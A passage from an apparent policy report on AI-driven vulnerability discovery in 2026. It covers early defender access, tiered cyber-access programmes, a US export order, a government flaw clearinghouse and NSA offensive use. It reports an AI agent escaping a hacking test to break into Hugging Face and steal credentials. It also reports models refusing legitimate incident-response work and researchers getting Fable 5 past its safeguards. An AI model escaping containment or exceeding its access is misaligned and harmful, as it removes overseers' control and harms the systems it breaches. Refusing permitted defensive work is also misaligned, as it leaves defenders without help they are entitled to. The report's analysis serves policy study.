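Researchers could learn more by comparing software that defenders searched early with similar software that they did not search early. They would need to compare the change in each group, because Anthropic chose important programs, which attackers were already more likely to target. In an invented example, attackers exploit 20 flaws in the early group in the six months before GLM-5.3 and 24 in the six months after. In the other group, the number rises from 10 to 20. If the number in the early group had also doubled, it would have reached 40, so early access seems to have prevented the exploitation of 16 flaws.

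That could overstate the benefit of early access, because attackers who find one program well repaired may move on to another. Suppose that without early access, exploited flaws would have risen by half in both groups, to 30 in the first and 15 in the second. Early access would then have prevented 6 in the first group but added 5 in the second, a net reduction of only one.

Another difficulty is that PHP belongs in the early group if the test is whether someone had scanned it with Mythos, but in the other group if the test is whether the important flaw was fixed before 28 August. A study should therefore record the date of each repair as well as the date of the scan. Even this may not be enough, because a repair can leave a related flaw behind. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported on 23 November that a further PHP flaw had reopened the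 attack path.

Anthropic could run a more direct check by looking up each flaw that attackers began to exploit after August in its own list of what its models had found. If many of those flaws had been listed but not yet fixed, that would suggest the models had found the right flaws but repairs had come too slowly. If few had been listed, the early search had missed the flaws attackers used. The hashes Anthropic has already published would let outsiders confirm that it had not added entries afterwards.

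A third comparison would use machines that run the same program. Researchers could take flaws that Mythos Preview found and defenders fixed, and count how often attackers use them to break into machines that never received the update. Frequent break-ins would suggest that the fixes protected the updated machines from real attacks. But some attackers would have learned of a flaw only by studying its fix, and researchers would have to exclude those cases to avoid overstating the benefit.

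## Who gets early access, and what states do with it

A lead helps only defenders who can use the leading model and people who rely on those defenders' software. Before GLM-5.3's weights came out in August 2026, Anthropic had chosen about 200 organisations for its restricted models, though in June it had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The US government also began to influence who got access. Its electronic spying agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), reportedly used Mythos for attack as well as defence.

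### From 50 partners to three tiers

Anthropic paid for much of the first group's work by offering the roughly 50 organisations it chose in April up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. It never published the full list of organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that month that the company had named only twelve, including itself.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's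 kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

The June group had 87 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3, compared with 143 for the April group. Those 87 days were fewer than the 107 a typical company took to install an ordinary fix, not counting the time needed to find the flaw and develop the fix.

In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code without direct access to the model. They received only a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because a customer who can't write to the model can't ask it for an exploit. The safety still depends on customers scanning only their own code, since an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's program.

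Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced direct access for a much wider group on 6 October, 39 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. These defenders missed the lead that began with Mythos Preview, but the newer models they got gave them a fresh lead over anyone using GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.2, released later in the autumn, is also cheaper, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price per token.

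The October programme has three tiers. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) explains that higher tiers block less hacking work but require stricter checks on identity and security. OpenAI divided its similar programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Monitoring networks, responding to break-ins, studying malicious software |
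| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations; Project Glasswing members move here | Work that needs the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, checking patches, responding to break-ins |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Building exploits and advanced research |

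OpenAI describes its approach as more open, and CyberScoop quotes it as saying that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it also vets applicants, and it has two tiers of access, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as ones for getting past a login. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Blue customers use the same model without its outer filters, and it completed 2.0% because the model itself still refused. The specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95%.

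These programmes protect more people than their membership lists show. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare among the companies that will use OpenAI's models to defend their own customers. Even so, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on 8 October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That day it began a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

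### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was only for selected partners and had fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

When the US government learned of this, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

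The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department often uses such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

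Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation allows controls when foreign military intelligence might obtain a product. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter raised this second concern about China and Russia.

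Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied to citizens of all countries, including allies. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

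Anthropic argued that the danger had been small because, in its tests, weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 kept nothing from China that it did not already have. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, though it named the models it had tested.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the company was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. It is not public how long they waited. PyTorchKR reports that only some vetted American organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1, until October, so allied defenders may have lagged behind American ones for months.

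It is also unclear how much defensive work the shutdown interrupted. Anthropic's account mentions only the two new models, and WireByte, a small news site, reported in *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) that Cisco and the security company Dragos still had preview access a week later. If all partners kept Mythos Preview, they lost little. But the order still showed foreign defenders that the US government could suddenly cut off their best tool.

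Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### Sharing flaws through the government

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order based on voluntary cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would divide up software scanning among groups to avoid duplication, would confirm the flaws they found, and would decide which patches to distribute first.

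Gold Eagle, the government's vulnerability clearinghouse, could help with the duplicate reports and long queues that overwhelmed maintainers in 2026, but it does not add people to write the patches. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported in August that experts considered the government's promises for the project overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

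The executive order also asked officials to design a scheme in which developers could give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Thirty days is about a fifth of the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders would lose that time only if a developer delayed their access so that the government could have the model first.

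The NSA helps run the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign networks. The order doesn't bar the agency from using flaws it learns about through the clearinghouse before companies repair them. Classified rules might forbid this, but a company deciding whether to share its unpatched flaws can't check whether they do.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to the SANS Institute, the models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and were looking for material connected with the test.

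Hugging Face had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. It first gave the log to leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The company then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log on the company's network.

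Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filter two weeks earlier to get the June order lifted, and had warned that the filter would block harmless requests more often. It is not known whether that change caused the refusals. If it did, a measure meant to keep hacking tools from China pushed an American company towards a Chinese model.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models will do (Fortune, 2026). This makes sense for reading an attack log, which gives an attacker little help. It is less convincing for building exploits, where GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that the case is not an argument against safeguards.

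### Why filters block defenders

A defender and an attacker may send a model the same request, such as asking how a piece of malicious code works, and the text alone often doesn't show whether the sender wants to stop the code or improve it. Anthropic therefore sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

A strict filter will block mostly honest users, because most users are honest. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10,000 requests about hacking, and attackers send 100 of them.

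| Filter | Attackers' requests that get through | Honest requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict: blocks 99% of attackers' requests and 20% of honest ones | 1 | 1,980 |
| Loose: blocks 80% of attackers' requests and 5% of honest ones | 20 | 495 |

With the strict filter, 95% of the blocked requests come from honest users. Vetting customers avoids part of this problem because it provides information that the request lacks. But vetting takes time, so it helps in an emergency only if the defender applied beforehand. Someone can also lie about their purpose or steal an approved user's account. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't stop an approved user who turns to crime.

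### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

A government that finds a software flaw can report it to the maintainer or keep it secret and use it to spy on or attack others. Keeping it secret also leaves computers in its own country vulnerable. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017.

An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to an office run by the NSA, which notifies the other agencies involved. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. A board of officials from intelligence, military and civilian agencies decides whether to disclose it, and the National Security Council handles disputes. Each year, the board reconsiders every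 flaw it has kept secret. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep some flaws out of this process, which also does not cover flaws that a company finds and reports itself.

AI makes a secret flaw less likely to stay secret. If outsiders have a 2% chance of finding a given flaw each month, the flaw has a 78% chance of staying secret for a year. If better models raise the monthly chance of discovery to 15%, its chance of staying secret that long falls to 14%, and a yearly review would come too late for most of the flaws the government had kept. These percentages are invented, but *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same effect. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the American process must change to handle the many flaws AI will find.

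The lead gives some idea of how long a flaw might stay secret. If similar models find similar flaws, then from late August a foreign agency using GLM-5.3 might find a flaw that the NSA found with Mythos Preview in April. This is a reason to report flaws early. But an agency could instead use each flaw quickly, especially if its own model can cheaply find replacements. The number of AI-found flaws that American agencies have reported or kept secret is not public.

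### What the NSA has done with Mythos

The evidence that American agencies use these models comes mainly from unnamed sources. In April two people told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, but they did not make clear what the agency was using it for. Other organisations with access were mostly using it to search their own systems for flaws.

The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it is unclear whether the agency has used the model in a live operation. The TechRepublic article also cites a March report that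 the Pentagon used Claude before and during the Iran war, but this might not have involved hacking, since Claude is a general-purpose model.

Anthropic worked with the NSA, a Pentagon agency, while in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. So even if a developer controls who uses its model and sets some limits on that use, the model will not necessarily be used only for defence.

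In December there was a dispute over secrecy about flaws in encryption, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* that both companies' models had found weaknesses in widely used methods, though not in the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Martin writes that the NSA had reportedly pressed AI companies to curb such research, and that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption.

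The NSA may have wanted to give people time to replace the weak methods, or to keep its ability to read other countries' messages. Either motive would lead it to make the same request, and the public evidence does not settle which mattered more. The ban also stops honest researchers from using Claude to test whether an encryption method is safe.

### How China sees the head start

Chinese companies have argued against a closed American head start more directly than Chinese officials have. The June order strengthened Z.ai's case for open defensive tools, though the company also gains customers if foreign companies stop trusting American services.

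Chinese officials have mostly commented on related disputes. President Xi Jinping's call for open source and the Ministry of Commerce's denials of copying do not address whether selected defenders should get a powerful model first. Reports that the NSA might use Mythos against Chinese networks give Beijing a reason to see the head start as a military advantage, but its private view is unknown.

The Chinese state also has its own way to learn of flaws early. Since 2021 it has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, which can be well before users have a fix. Chinese agencies could use that time to protect their own networks or to attack others. It is not publicly known how often they do either, or whether they had models like GLM-5.3 before their public release.
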